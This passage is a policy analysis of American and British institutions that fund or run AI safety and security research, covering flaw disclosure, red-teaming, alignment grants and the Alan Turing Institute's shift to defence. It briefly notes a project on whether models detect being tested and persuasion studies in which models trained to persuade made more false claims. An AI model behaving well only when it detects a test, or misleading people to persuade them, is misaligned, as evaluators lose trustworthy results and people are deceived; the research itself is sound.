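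The team works alongside the CERT Coordination Center, another part of the institute, which has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026 the two gained a new source of reports, FLARE-AI, a public website that SEI staff helped to build. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains how a report travels from the site to the companies concerned:

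1. Someone who finds a flaw fills in a form on the website, which turns the answers into a report in a standard format that other software can read.
2. The reporter chooses who should receive it. The options include the institute, government agencies, databases of AI incidents, and the companies that develop or host models.
3. A report to the institute arrives in VINCE, its online system for coordinating disclosure. Staff from the CERT center and AISIRT review it and decide whether to act.
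4. The staff look for other products with the same weakness. A reporter may have found it in one chatbot, although dozens of products use the same underlying model.
5. If the flaw is serious enough, they arrange disclosure with the developers, vendors and other companies affected, who can work on a fix with the coordinators in VINCE.
6. They can then give the flaw an identifying number, from a list that security staff everywhere use, and publish a note to warn users.

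The fourth step is the main improvement on telling only one company about a problem. That company can fix its own product, but it may not know who else is affected and has little reason to find out.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Notes Database* illustrates the last step. On 1 September 2026 the center published a note on Transformers, Hugging Face's popular software library for running AI models. The library could save code from a remote source to a user's disk before checking that the user had consented. The database also lists flaws in wireless earbuds and a video game. The center corrects its mistakes publicly, and in August it retracted a note about a home router.

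The Transformers flaw was an ordinary software fault in an AI product, so the usual process suited it well. The leaders of AISIRT said in 2024 that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, and in cases like this they are right. But Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that machine-learning models need their own process. Engineers can correct a faulty line of code, but if a certain phrase gets a model to produce dangerous advice, there may be no line to correct, and blocking that phrase may not stop a similar one. It can also be unclear who should fix a model that treats one group of people worse than another. FLARE-AI accepts reports of flaws beyond security, but the steps that follow a report were designed for faults that a vendor can repair.

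### Why an ordinary department could not do this

The institute is a federally funded research and development centre, an organisation that works for the government over the long term but is run by an outside body, in this case Carnegie Mellon. According to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, such a centre must be independent and free of conflicts of interest, and generally cannot compete with private companies. In return, it can see sensitive government and company data that an ordinary contractor could not. A software company can therefore describe an unrepaired flaw to the institute with less fear that the information will reach a competitor. K&L Gates gives its name to an ethics initiative at Carnegie Mellon, so the firm may be inclined to think well of the university.

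A computer science department has different duties. Its professors want to publish, advise companies and sometimes start their own, and its students leave after a few years. It might study how to handle flaws, and do it well for a while, but a company with an urgent problem during the summer break needs somebody who will answer and keep the details secret. The institute can pay permanent staff to do this because the Defense Department renewed its contract for five years from July 2025, with a maximum value of $1.5 billion.

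Federal agencies use the work. VINCE already receives reports for the disclosure programme of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main federal body for civilian cybersecurity. In July 2026 the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a Treasury-led clearinghouse that uses advanced AI to help find and rank security flaws. The announcement did not mention Carnegie Mellon, but CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that officials said they had worked with the institute on VINCE. The article calls VINCE a new platform, although it dates from 2020. Gold Eagle collects reports and sends some of them to VINCE for disclosure.

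This arrangement raises legal questions that the older programme did not. The Defense Department sponsors the institute, which can work for other agencies, such as the Treasury, only under limited conditions. The institute must also disclose its affairs fully to the department, which may worry a company that has reported a flaw in confidence. K&L Gates warned that a report sent through a university's platform might not count as sharing information with the government, and the company could then lose the protection that federal law gives to such sharing. That protection was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended it.

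### What security practice adds to model testing

The Center for Advanced Red Teaming is part of the University at Albany's College of Emergency Preparedness, Homeland Security and Cybersecurity. Gary Ackerman and Brandon Behlendorf founded it in 2019 because they believed there was almost no rigorous research on red-teaming. The method came from the armed forces, which used independent teams to play the enemy and find weaknesses in their own plans. The university still cites military manuals, including a 2011 navy handbook, as sources for good practice, along with work on biological threats.

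Security red-teaming starts with an attacker, while a model test usually starts with a list of questions. Suppose a bank gives its call-centre staff an AI assistant. A tester might send it a thousand requests for customers' account details and count how many it refuses. A red team would first decide who wants the details, what he already knows, and how much time and money he has. It might find that a fraudster doesn't need to trick the assistant, because he can phone the bank, pretend to be a customer and get an employee to ask it for the details. The customer would lose her money even though the assistant would pass the test, since it is supposed to answer employees.

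The red team can also learn whether anyone at the bank noticed the attack and how long the bank took to respond. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon similarly argue that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of cyber red-teaming, whose purpose is to help defenders protect systems in real conditions. On that view, trying to make a chatbot produce forbidden text is only part of a tester's job.

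However, such exercises are expensive and hard to repeat. Their results depend on the skill of the team, so a bank that ran one exercise on each of two assistants could not be sure which was safer. Refusal counts are cruder but easier to compare. An agency needs both methods if it wants to know how a model has changed and whether an attack would succeed.

Albany offered its experience to NIST when it joined the consortium. Nolan (2024), in *UAlbany Partners on New U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*, reports that the centre had run exercises on four continents for governments and companies. The university promised to help with the social side of AI, ways to identify harmful capabilities, secure development, and places to test new systems. Behlendorf wanted to make red-teaming "rigorous, scientific and consistent".

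Nolan mentions no federal money for this work, and there seems to be no public product that the centre gave NIST, only an announcement of participation. Albany was still a member in October 2026, although red-teaming was among the skills NIST had stopped asking for. The centre could probably still contribute through the groups on testing and evaluation, where its skills remain relevant under another name.

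### Policy analysis at Georgetown

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) publishes reports and data on AI and security for officials and legislators, and its researchers testify before congressional committees. Georgetown opened it in 2019 with a grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, so it did not depend on a federal agency to start.

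Some of CSET's staff could also work in a technical laboratory. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow, has a doctorate in computer science and AI, according to his CSET profile. He previously worked with MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, where he helped set up NIST's research programme on attacks against machine learning. A fellow with this background can tell an official whether a proposed test would work, as well as whether it would be legal or popular.

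In its advice on red-teaming, CSET points out that researchers and policymakers mean different things by the term, depending on the kind of system they have in mind. They mostly apply it to generative models, and some of the methods do not suit other systems or have never been tried on them. Debates about AI safety concentrate on general-purpose systems, so they often leave out specialised scientific models.

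The definition of red-teaming could affect what a rule requires in practice. If a law required companies to red-team their models but did not define the term, one company might spend a month simulating attackers while another had two employees type questions for an afternoon, and both could claim to have complied. A specialised model for designing proteins might not be covered at all, even if it posed a greater biological risk than a chatbot.

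It is difficult to show that any agency acted on this advice. Testimony shows that a committee wanted to hear from the centre, but legislators may have several reasons for a vote and seldom credit a report. CSET also belongs to the NIST consortium, but membership does not prove influence either. Shea-Blymyer's work for NIST shows that expertise moves between government and universities, but he did it before he joined the centre.

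### Are mixed groups worth the trouble?

These four cases are not a fair test of whether disciplines do better together, because nobody has given the same task to a mixed group and to a group from one field. The best evidence is work that would have come out differently without one of the disciplines. The copyright study is one example, since the legal distinction gave the computer scientists a reason to build a second, less accurate tool that a court could understand. The handling of flaws is another, because it needs people who understand the model, people who know the affected networks and someone who can explain the problem to a vendor.

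Researchers from several disciplines can share a centre without working together on every project. AIMSEC lists papers on transplant guidance, the reliability of language models and cultural detail in AI-generated stories, and many seem to be the ordinary work of professors in their own fields. Even if these papers are good, they are weak evidence for the value of combining disciplines.

Work that mixes disciplines can also be slow. Choong and colleagues published their scenarios twenty months after NIST announced the Carnegie Mellon grant, and the tests that will use them have not yet been run. FLARE-AI grew out of a 2024 workshop and took about two years to reach the public. AI companies replaced their leading models several times in those periods. Some of the delay would occur in any field, because recruiting experts and getting approval from two ethics boards take time. AIMSEC's researchers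 also listed 14 publications in the first half of 2026, although most were preprints, released before peer review.

Short grants make it harder to keep a mixed team together once its members have learned to understand each other. The five projects that TRAILS funded in 2026 received between $40,000 and $160,000 each, and the smallest grant would not pay a postdoctoral researcher for a year. The institute intends the grants to produce early results that teams can use to apply for larger sums elsewhere, so a team may have to start looking for its next grant almost as soon as it begins work.

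A large contract offers more, though not complete, security. In October 2025, Carnegie Mellon laid off 75 people at the Software Engineering Institute, a tenth of the institute's staff, three months after the Defense Department had renewed its contract. Higher Ed Dive reports that the university's vice president for research blamed the institute's unusual financial structure and changes in federal funding priorities. The contract allows the government to spend up to $1.5 billion but does not require it to spend the full amount.

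The career problem is probably the hardest to solve with money alone. Universities usually promote professors for papers in the leading journals and conferences of their own field. A law professor gets little credit for a computing paper with seven authors, and a computer scientist may get none for a memo that persuades an agency to change a test. The risk is greatest for junior academics. Behlendorf, for example, was an assistant professor, normally an untenured rank, when he directed Albany's centre and offered its help to NIST. The Software Engineering Institute and CSET partly avoid the problem by employing research staff specifically for this work, but those jobs depend on continued funding from sponsors.

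## Britain's AI Security Institute: grants, shared staff and joint experiments

Members of the American consortium pay NIST a fee and cover their own research costs, whereas Britain's AI Security Institute gives universities grants. It also shares some of its staff with them and runs experiments with academics who publish the results in scientific journals. A university can gain much more from these arrangements than from NIST's, but part of the money comes from AI companies, and the institute's largest grant scheme has had only one round.

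### The first grants

The institute's first grants paid for research on systemic safety, the risks that arise when hospitals, courts, banks and other parts of society come to rely on AI. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* put the first phase at £4 million of the scheme's £8.5 million. The institute funded 20 projects with up to £200,000 each, and 17 of them involved at least one university. Researchers in AI and legal technology at Ulster University set out to study the use of AI agents in judicial decisions. Carl Macrae at Nottingham proposed to work out how organisations could investigate AI incidents and learn from them. At Oxford, the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang won a grant to study how AI systems should handle hard choices.

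Outsiders did most of the work of selecting grant applications. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) ran the process with Innovate UK, which funds research in business. EPSRC is an arm's-length funder, meaning that it spends public money on research but chooses projects without direction from ministers. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, more than 150 external reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, which an expert panel then assessed. The institute made the final choice.

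In March 2025, a month after the government replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, the institute opened a Challenge Fund with grants of £50,000 to £200,000. The fund concentrated on security problems, such as cyberattacks, misuse and attempts to get round a model's safeguards, but also accepted other proposals. At the end of May 2026, the institute's *Grants* page still listed only the original 20 systemic projects, with no sign of a second phase. The institute seems to have shifted its funding towards computer scientists and away from scholars who study workplaces or courts.

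### The Alignment Project

The institute launched a much larger fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025. It pays for research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and began with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared that sum with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had given to technical alignment work the year before.

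By 20 February 2026 new backers had raised the total to £27 million. That day the government announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, with an average of about £450,000 per project. Recipients can also get cloud computing, and a researcher at the institute advises them throughout. The launch announcement, quoted in Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025), offered computing worth up to £5 million.

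Some of the funded work comes from outside computer science. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI systems. One of their subjects is memory. Developers can design an AI system to forget what it has learned, which employers cannot do with employees, and this gives the people who write the system's rules an extra tool.

At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training. Existing optimisers produce good models, but researchers find it hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, and the team will test whether that lets developers steer training towards better-aligned models.

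Stanford University's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more projects there. Ben Van Roy is writing a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. A team led by the statistician John Duchi will study what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

In Germany, the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen received two years of funding for five full-time researchers, who will study whether models can detect that someone is testing them. Britain's institute has a direct interest in the answer, because its test results are of little use if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test.

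All three projects the institute highlighted in February are in North America. The fund pays for research wherever the institute finds it, and supporting British universities is not its main purpose. This makes sense if good alignment researchers are scarce, but it means British universities cannot rely on the fund to build up a department.

### Who chose the 60 projects

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage competition. Applicants first sent a short proposal, with 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. Institute staff called research sponsors judged the proposals on relevance, originality, feasibility, practical use and the strength of the team. Shortlisted applicants then spent about a month working with a sponsor, who helped them improve the research plan and budget. Finally, a panel that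 excluded the sponsors assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions.

The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. So its staff rejected about seven in eight proposals before the independent panel saw any. In the systemic safety scheme, external reviewers had made the first cut and the institute had made the final selection.

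The institute kept sponsors off the panel because they might favour applicants they had helped. This protects the final stage well against favouritism, but the panel could choose only among proposals the institute already liked and had helped to write. The timetable allowed only a week between the deadline and the shortlist, though staff could read early applications sooner. An unusual idea from an unknown researcher probably had its best chance of a careful reading in the second stage, if it got that far.

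One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, to develop what it calls Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio also sits on the fund's expert advisory board, which the AI Security Institute says guides the project's direction and research focus. The institute has promised in its rules that assessors will consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and nothing suggests that the advisers chose the grant recipients. But the announcement does not mention Bengio's seat on the board or explain how the institute handled it.

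LawZero may well have deserved the money. Alignment is a small field, and its best-known researchers are the natural people both to advise a fund and to apply to it. The institute could settle most doubts by publishing which advisers and assessors withdrew from which decisions.

### What a university agrees to

The fund pays all of a project's eligible costs, including salaries, while British research councils normally cover 80% of the full cost. The university owns any intellectual property it develops but must let the Alignment Project use it anywhere free of charge and license it to others.

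The terms on publication are less clear. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the type of project and the source of its funding. Ordinary grants would generally follow standard reporting rules, while projects backed by venture capital might have commercial information to protect. Universities receive grants, so they will probably face fewer limits than start-ups, and there is no equivalent of NIST's rule that members wait for the collective results. However, the guidance does not promise academics a right to publish, and it advises them to check with the funder before releasing findings.

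Universities typically cannot negotiate the funding agreement, so two professors in the same department could hold Alignment Project grants with different rules on publication. A university should read the publication clause in each agreement before it assigns a doctoral student to the work.

The institute pays monthly in arrears and ties the payments to progress reports, so the university has to spend its own money first. The agreement ends if the lead researcher moves to another university. Doctoral students cannot lead a project unless the university employs them, and the grant cannot cover a full four-year doctorate. The recommended length is 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months for projects that the institute funds directly, although the Tübingen team got two years. Good postdoctoral researchers are hard to recruit for a job that may end within a year.

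### The second round

The February announcement promised a second round in the summer of 2026, and in mid-March the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* still told researchers to expect one. By mid-August the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, said that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The institute expected to offer other academic grants instead, but gave no reason for the change. The second round does not seem to have opened since.

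This matters most to the 740 or more teams that did not win grants in 2025. The institute had told them they could revise their proposals and apply again, and some may have stayed together in the hope of doing so. The £120 million that the Treasury promised the institute in October could pay for new grants, but until the institute announces any, a university would be unwise to hire anyone in the expectation of a future round.

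### Academics who hold two posts

Academics who take a job at the institute work for the government, but some also keep a university post. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) lists Kobi Hackenburg and Christopher Summerfield at both the institute and the University of Oxford.

Such academics can bring university methods into government and take the government's questions back to their students. They can also publish under their own names, which many officials cannot do. Sharing staff with a university may be the institute's cheapest way to hire senior scientists who would not give up a permanent chair.

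But he has two employers whose interests may differ. If a professor with both posts found that a safeguard the government had praised did not work, his university would want him to publish, while officials might prefer to wait. Grants create a second conflict. Oxford researchers shared in three of the 20 systemic safety awards, and the institute made the final selection. Oxford is one of Britain's largest centres of AI research and external reviewers had drawn up the shortlist, so the awards are not a sign of favouritism. Still, anyone with a post at Oxford should stay out of such decisions.

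The Alignment Project's conflict-of-interest rules cover who assesses an application, but not what a member of the institute's staff can publish about the institute or whether he can criticise it in his other job. Those points depend on his contracts with the two employers. Readers of a joint paper get some protection from seeing that an author has two affiliations, but the author list does not show how he divides his time or who had to approve the text.

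Advisers are less closely tied to the institute. Andrea Lincoln of Boston University, Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley and Marcelo Mattar of New York University sit on the Alignment Project's board while working full-time elsewhere. They can help steer the research without becoming officials, and they risk less if they disagree with the government.

### The persuasion experiments

The best-known joint research is a study of whether chatbots can change people's political opinions and what makes some more persuasive than others. Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, in which 19 language models argued about 707 political issues. They also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. The study later appeared in *Science*.

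The experiments pointed to post-training and prompting as causes of AI's persuasive power. Post-training is extra training that developers give a model after it has learned to use language. When used here to make models more persuasive, it increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. Prompting, the written instructions a model receives before a conversation, increased it by up to 27%. Many people fear other causes, such as AI tailoring its message to each voter or companies building larger models.

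These figures are relative increases. If an ordinary chatbot moved people's opinions by 10 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% increase would raise that to about 15 points.

The methods worked because they led the models to produce a lot of relevant information quickly. But the techniques that made the models more persuasive also systematically increased the share of their claims that were wrong. A developer who trains a chatbot only to persuade may therefore get one that misleads people, even if nobody asked it to lie.

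The finding matters for regulation because a rule that applied only to the largest models would miss a smaller model that a political campaign had trained to persuade. Limits on the use of personal data may help protect privacy, but they would not remove most of the persuasive effect.

The first study compared AI systems with each other, so it did not show whether they could out-persuade a skilled human. The June 2026 preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included members of the public, professional canvassers, world championship debaters, and the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament that the researchers organised to find skilled persuaders.

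The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even though the experts could choose their issues and research them beforehand, had hours of live practice and could earn bonuses of £1,000. The experts lost again in a follow-up, where they were given a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past performance and see what the AI would have written at key moments.

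The experts managed a tie only when the researchers also slowed the AI to human speed and limited it to messages of human length. This supports the earlier study's explanation, because these limits stopped the AI from supplying more information than a person can type. It also suggests that the experts' arguments were about as good, sentence for sentence, as the AI's.

However, both studies measured persuasion under conditions that favour a chatbot. The participants had agreed to take part, whereas a real voter can close the window. Writing also removes much of what a canvasser or debater normally relies on, such as voice, appearance and the ability to read a face. A canvasser might do better against the AI in person than these results imply. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed.

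### What the academics added

Joint papers seldom show who did what, but the author list of the *Science* study gives some indication. Five of its ten authors had only university posts, at Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. Three worked only for the institute, and Hackenburg and Summerfield had both affiliations. The institute's engineers were probably better equipped to post-train language models and run 19 of them at once. The academics came from universities where researchers have measured political opinion for decades.

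This kind of experience affects how studies are designed. A team that tested persuasion on only a handful of issues could not tell whether the chatbot was persuasive or the issues were easy. With 707 issues, the second explanation is unlikely. In the 2026 study, the researchers preregistered all four experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data, so they could not pick out a flattering comparison afterwards and present it as the one they had planned. Preregistration is common in psychology but much less so in the testing of AI models, where a team can rerun an evaluation until it gets a score it likes.

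University ethics committees are used to deciding what researchers must tell participants before and after a study. These decisions matter more when some of a chatbot's arguments may be false. The institute relies on similar checks for its grants. Applicants to the Alignment Project had to declare any ethical approval they needed, and the funders would then decide whether funding could start before they obtained that approval.

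Peer review also helped because a government body that studies how to change political opinions will attract suspicion, however good its reasons. Publication in *Science* meant that scientists with no stake in the institute had examined the methods, which cannot happen for findings the institute keeps private.

### Company money in the Alignment Project

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of its total funding. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had backed it from the start, and Microsoft joined at the same time as OpenAI. The February announcement did not include the amount each of the other companies gave. OpenAI said that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe, and that it wanted to support ideas researchers could pursue outside the leading companies.

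The companies also have a commercial interest in alignment research, because a model that does what its users intend is easier to sell. The fund's licence to use and sublicense grant holders' inventions seems to let it pass useful results on to its backers. Companies might be less willing to fund research on whether governments should delay or ban some of their models. The fund accepts proposals on governance and policy, but they must fit its priorities, which are mainly about preventing harmful behaviour by AI systems.

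A backer could also influence which projects get money. OpenAI said its contribution would not affect the selection and would only increase the number of teams the fund could support, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* on the news aggregator Particle.news. This is plausible for the first round, since the institute had planned to make its decisions in November 2025, three months before it announced OpenAI's gift. But the application guidance allowed every funder in the coalition, which already included Anthropic and Amazon, to "review and score applications according to their own criteria".

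The guidance does not specify how much weight a funder's score carried, and there is no public evidence that any company blocked or promoted a project. The independent panel is a safeguard against such influence. The variety of backers is another, because a government or charity in the coalition could have funded a proposal that a company found awkward and wanted to block.

Still, the funding is not all pooled. The British science department paid for the Tübingen team, while Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reports that its researchers' grants came through a Canadian programme. If different funders pay for different projects, OpenAI's money may support particular teams, and the terms on publication can vary with the source. The February announcement did not identify each project's funder. Readers would need that information to judge, for example, a study that found OpenAI's safety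 methods better than a rival's.

The advisory board has a similar problem. The government's list of advisers mentions Sydney Levine's post at Google DeepMind, but it describes Zico Kolter only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon and leaves out his connection with OpenAI.

### Nvidia's computing and the two new laboratories

In October 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, made a much larger corporate pledge. It promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years to work on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. That is $50 million a year, more than half the AI Security Institute's own annual budget. In its report on the pledge, CNA mentioned incidents in which agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI had behaved in ways their developers did not want.

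Most of the computing is for the wider British research community. A share will go to Imperial College London and to two new university laboratories, which the government had announced in June in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*:

- The British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD), led by Oxford with University College London and Imperial, works on AI that learns more efficiently and adapts to new situations.
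- The Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab (SOFAIR), led by University College London with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh, is developing open-source AI that can run on widely available hardware, perhaps including home computers.

The two will share up to £60 million of public money from EPSRC over six years, along with publicly funded computing worth tens of millions more. Each has £2 million to recruit at least ten doctoral students. This funding is steadier than the Alignment Project's, since a student who starts now can expect to finish before the money runs out.

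Neither laboratory belongs to the AI Security Institute, and the government founded them mainly to make AI cheaper, more dependable and easier to adopt. These aims overlap with safety, since a more reliable system is usually a safer one, and Jakob Foerster, who directs BOLD, wants AI that is better aligned with human needs. But more efficient learning also makes AI more capable, so some computing given for safety could speed up the technology whose risks the institute studies.

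Some of this research needs a lot of computing. The Stanford optimiser may work on a small model but fail on a large one, and the team will have to try it at scale to find out. Tests of AI agents can involve running many copies of a model for hours. A university that turned down company help would have to ask the state for computing or limit itself to smaller experiments.

British academics would still depend on Nvidia if they refused its gift, because Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the University of Bristol, already runs on Nvidia chips. But because that hardware was bought, Bristol would keep it after a dispute with the company, while a laboratory that had planned its research around donated cloud computing could lose access when the five years ended.

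Nvidia has a direct interest in some of the results. The research will include work with Nvidia products, among them OpenShell, software for running agents securely. Academics may find serious flaws in OpenShell, which would help everyone who uses it. Whatever they find, they will also help Nvidia make it a standard tool. If a laboratory such as SOFAIR succeeds, it could reduce demand for Nvidia's most expensive chips.

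The most important safeguard would be an independent body to decide who gets the computing, but neither Nvidia nor the government appears to have named one. Researchers will access the computing through Nvidia's British cloud partners, but Nvidia has not yet settled the providers, technical design or commercial terms. In Imperial's student newspaper, *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (Carrillo, 2026) reported that, a week after the announcement, the college had given no details of which projects or departments would benefit.

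If Nvidia or its partners chose who received the computing, a chipmaker would decide which safety questions British academics could study at scale. EPSRC would be an obvious alternative, since it already funds both laboratories and ran the competition for the institute's first grants. Nvidia could still end its support after five years, but it would not know in advance whether the computing would go to researchers who wanted to test its products or do without them.

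## The Alan Turing Institute and British intelligence partnerships

The AI Security Institute belongs to a government department, so ministers can set its priorities directly. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, is a charity with its own trustees and university backing. Yet in July 2025 the technology secretary asked it to concentrate on defence and national security, and within weeks it agreed to do more of that work. British universities have also joined intelligence agency partnerships that served national security from the start. Academics can find out about the restrictions in these partnerships before applying, but the restrictions are much tighter than at the Turing Institute.

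### A charity that depends on the state

The Turing opened in 2015 to work on AI in areas including health, environmental sustainability, defence and security, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*. More than a dozen research universities back it, including Cambridge, Oxford and University College London. It pools their researchers so that it can attempt projects too large for any one university.

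Trustees of a British charity must act in its interests and spend its money on its stated purposes. Unlike civil servants, they do not take orders from ministers. But Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* reports that the Turing received most of its £45 million income in the year to March 2024 from the government. EPSRC, the arm's-length funder that also ran the AI Security Institute's first grant competition, had promised it £100 million over five years, or £20 million a year, which is about 44% of its 2023-24 income. The trustees could legally refuse a minister's request, but the institute could hardly afford to lose the grant.

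The institute was in difficulty before any minister intervened. In April 2024 an independent panel found clear value in its work but called its governance a "hindrance" (Times Higher Education, *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’*, 2024). The panel still recommended another five years of funding in its review, which EPSRC (2024) published with the institute's response. By then the institute already had a strategy called Turing 2.0, and it later reduced its number of projects in line with a refreshed version.

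More than 90 staff at the Alan Turing Institute complained to its board in 2024 about a cost-cutting programme that included redundancies, and the institute later told about 50 of its 400 or more employees that their jobs were at risk. In May 2025 a member of the House of Lords said that the institute was closing at least 21 projects. According to Westminster Brief's *Science and Innovation*, the minister said in the same debate that the Turing was an independent organisation and was handling the changes "internally".

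### The letter of July 2025

Two months later Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the board. Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025) reproduces an answer from Lord Vallance, a minister, who said Kyle had proposed in the letter a shift to "national security, defence and sovereign capability". Sovereign capability usually means technology that a country can build and run without depending on others. Vallance said the institute had made progress but still needed to move away from a broad portfolio of projects.

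Kyle also wrote that the reforms "should lead to reduced dependency" on government funding from 2026-27. This is hard to reconcile with his other request, because the government is the main customer for defence and intelligence research. The Turing could sell more work to defence companies or win contracts from the defence ministry instead of relying on a core grant, but public money would still fund the ministry's contracts, and the ministry would choose the research questions.

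Staff said that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding, but JawaPos' *Institut AI Unggulan Inggris Didesak Reformasi Strategis Usai Dinilai Kurang Efektif* (2026), an Indonesian article based on reporting by the Guardian, describes a milder threat to review the funding if the institute did not change. The board would have taken either threat seriously because the institute relied on one grant for so much of its income.

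On 15 August the chief executive, Jean Innes, and the chair, Doug Gurr, published their reply. They agreed to "step up" work on defence, national security and sovereign capabilities, as Times Higher Education reported the same day.

Also in August, staff whistleblowers complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They accused the institute's leadership of misusing public funds, overseeing a toxic culture and failing to deliver the charity's mission, and warned that Kyle's threat had brought the institute close to collapse. Gurr later told the BBC there was "no substance" to the accusations (*Turing AI Institute boss denies accusations of 'toxic internal culture'*).

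The commission had already opened a compliance case when Innes announced her resignation in early September. Civil Society's headline, *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025), links her departure to the government, but her own staff were also in revolt, and either could have been enough to make her leave. At that point, the institute was still promising more work on health and the environment, alongside defence and national security.

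### The regulator's advice and the funder's review

The Charity Commission closed its case without a formal investigation. According to Briefly's *Charity Commission warns Alan Turing Institute of its legal duties after complaints*, the commission gave the trustees guidance on their legal duties and warned that it could contact them again if they ignored the guidance. Jennifer Sigafoos, an outside commentator, took this to mean that the commission was not fully satisfied with the trustees' conduct. Her reading seems fair, since a regulator has little reason to explain duties to trustees who are plainly meeting them.

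UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public funding body that includes EPSRC, published harsher findings from an independent midterm review in April 2026. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* credits the Turing with scientific excellence but reports that its strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The panel recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". It also wanted clearer priorities, stronger governance, an agreed way to measure value for money, and board seats for important stakeholders.

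The panel also recommended reinstating external scientific advice and scrutiny, which implies that the institute had let them lapse. This recommendation may matter more to academics than the choice of mission. Outside scientists can tell the board that a project is weak or that it is closing a good one, and they have less to fear from the chief executive than staff do. The proposal for the board is harder to judge because UKRI does not name the stakeholders. Seats for the defence ministry would affect the institute differently from seats for the universities.

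George Williamson, who had worked on national security in government, became chief executive in May 2026. Gurr had left in April to chair the Competition and Markets Authority, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'*. Both people who had answered Kyle's letter therefore left within a year of it.

UKRI gave the institute until September 2026 to produce a plan, which independent assessors would examine. At the end of November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had found "positive progress" towards better value for the taxpayer. This finding is an improvement on April's verdict, but it does not establish that the institute now provides good value.

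### What the Turing works on now

The Alan Turing Institute still worked on more than defence in late 2026. Its *Vacancy Search Results* for October list its mission areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research in AI. Health, one of its original subjects, is missing. Standard text in job advertisements can lag behind a strategy or simplify it, so this is only rough evidence of how the institute divides its money.

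One of those vacancies, for a distinguished scientist to lead on "sovereign language modelling", shows what sovereign capability may mean in practice. The post is permanent, pays £96,000 to £115,000, and is in the fundamental research directorate rather than the defence one. A researcher there could spend years on basic language model research that would interest any computing department, while the institute presented the work to ministers as a national asset.

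Universities also receive money for some of the defence work. *Partnering with the EPSRC funds vital defence research*, from the defence ministry's science laboratory (Dstl), describes a two-year, £1.25 million project that Richard Walters of the Turing leads with researchers from Warwick, Southampton, Heriot-Watt and Cardiff. Intelligence analysts have too much data to read and must decide what to look at first. The team is building an AI system that recommends which existing data to review and which new data would be most useful to collect. It has to explain its recommendations, because an analyst may need to defend a decision with serious consequences.

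The project came out of a "sandpit", a week-long meeting where 60 academics, government scientists and security officials worked out proposals together. Two of the proposals won funding. Walters liked the direct access to people with real problems, and thought the format had made the projects more ambitious. His own project includes research on human factors and AI ethics. But in a sandpit, the general question is set before the academics arrive. Here it was how AI could support decisions in defence and national security. An academic who thought analysts should not use AI for some of those decisions could have said so during the week, but would have found it hard to turn the objection into a winning proposal.

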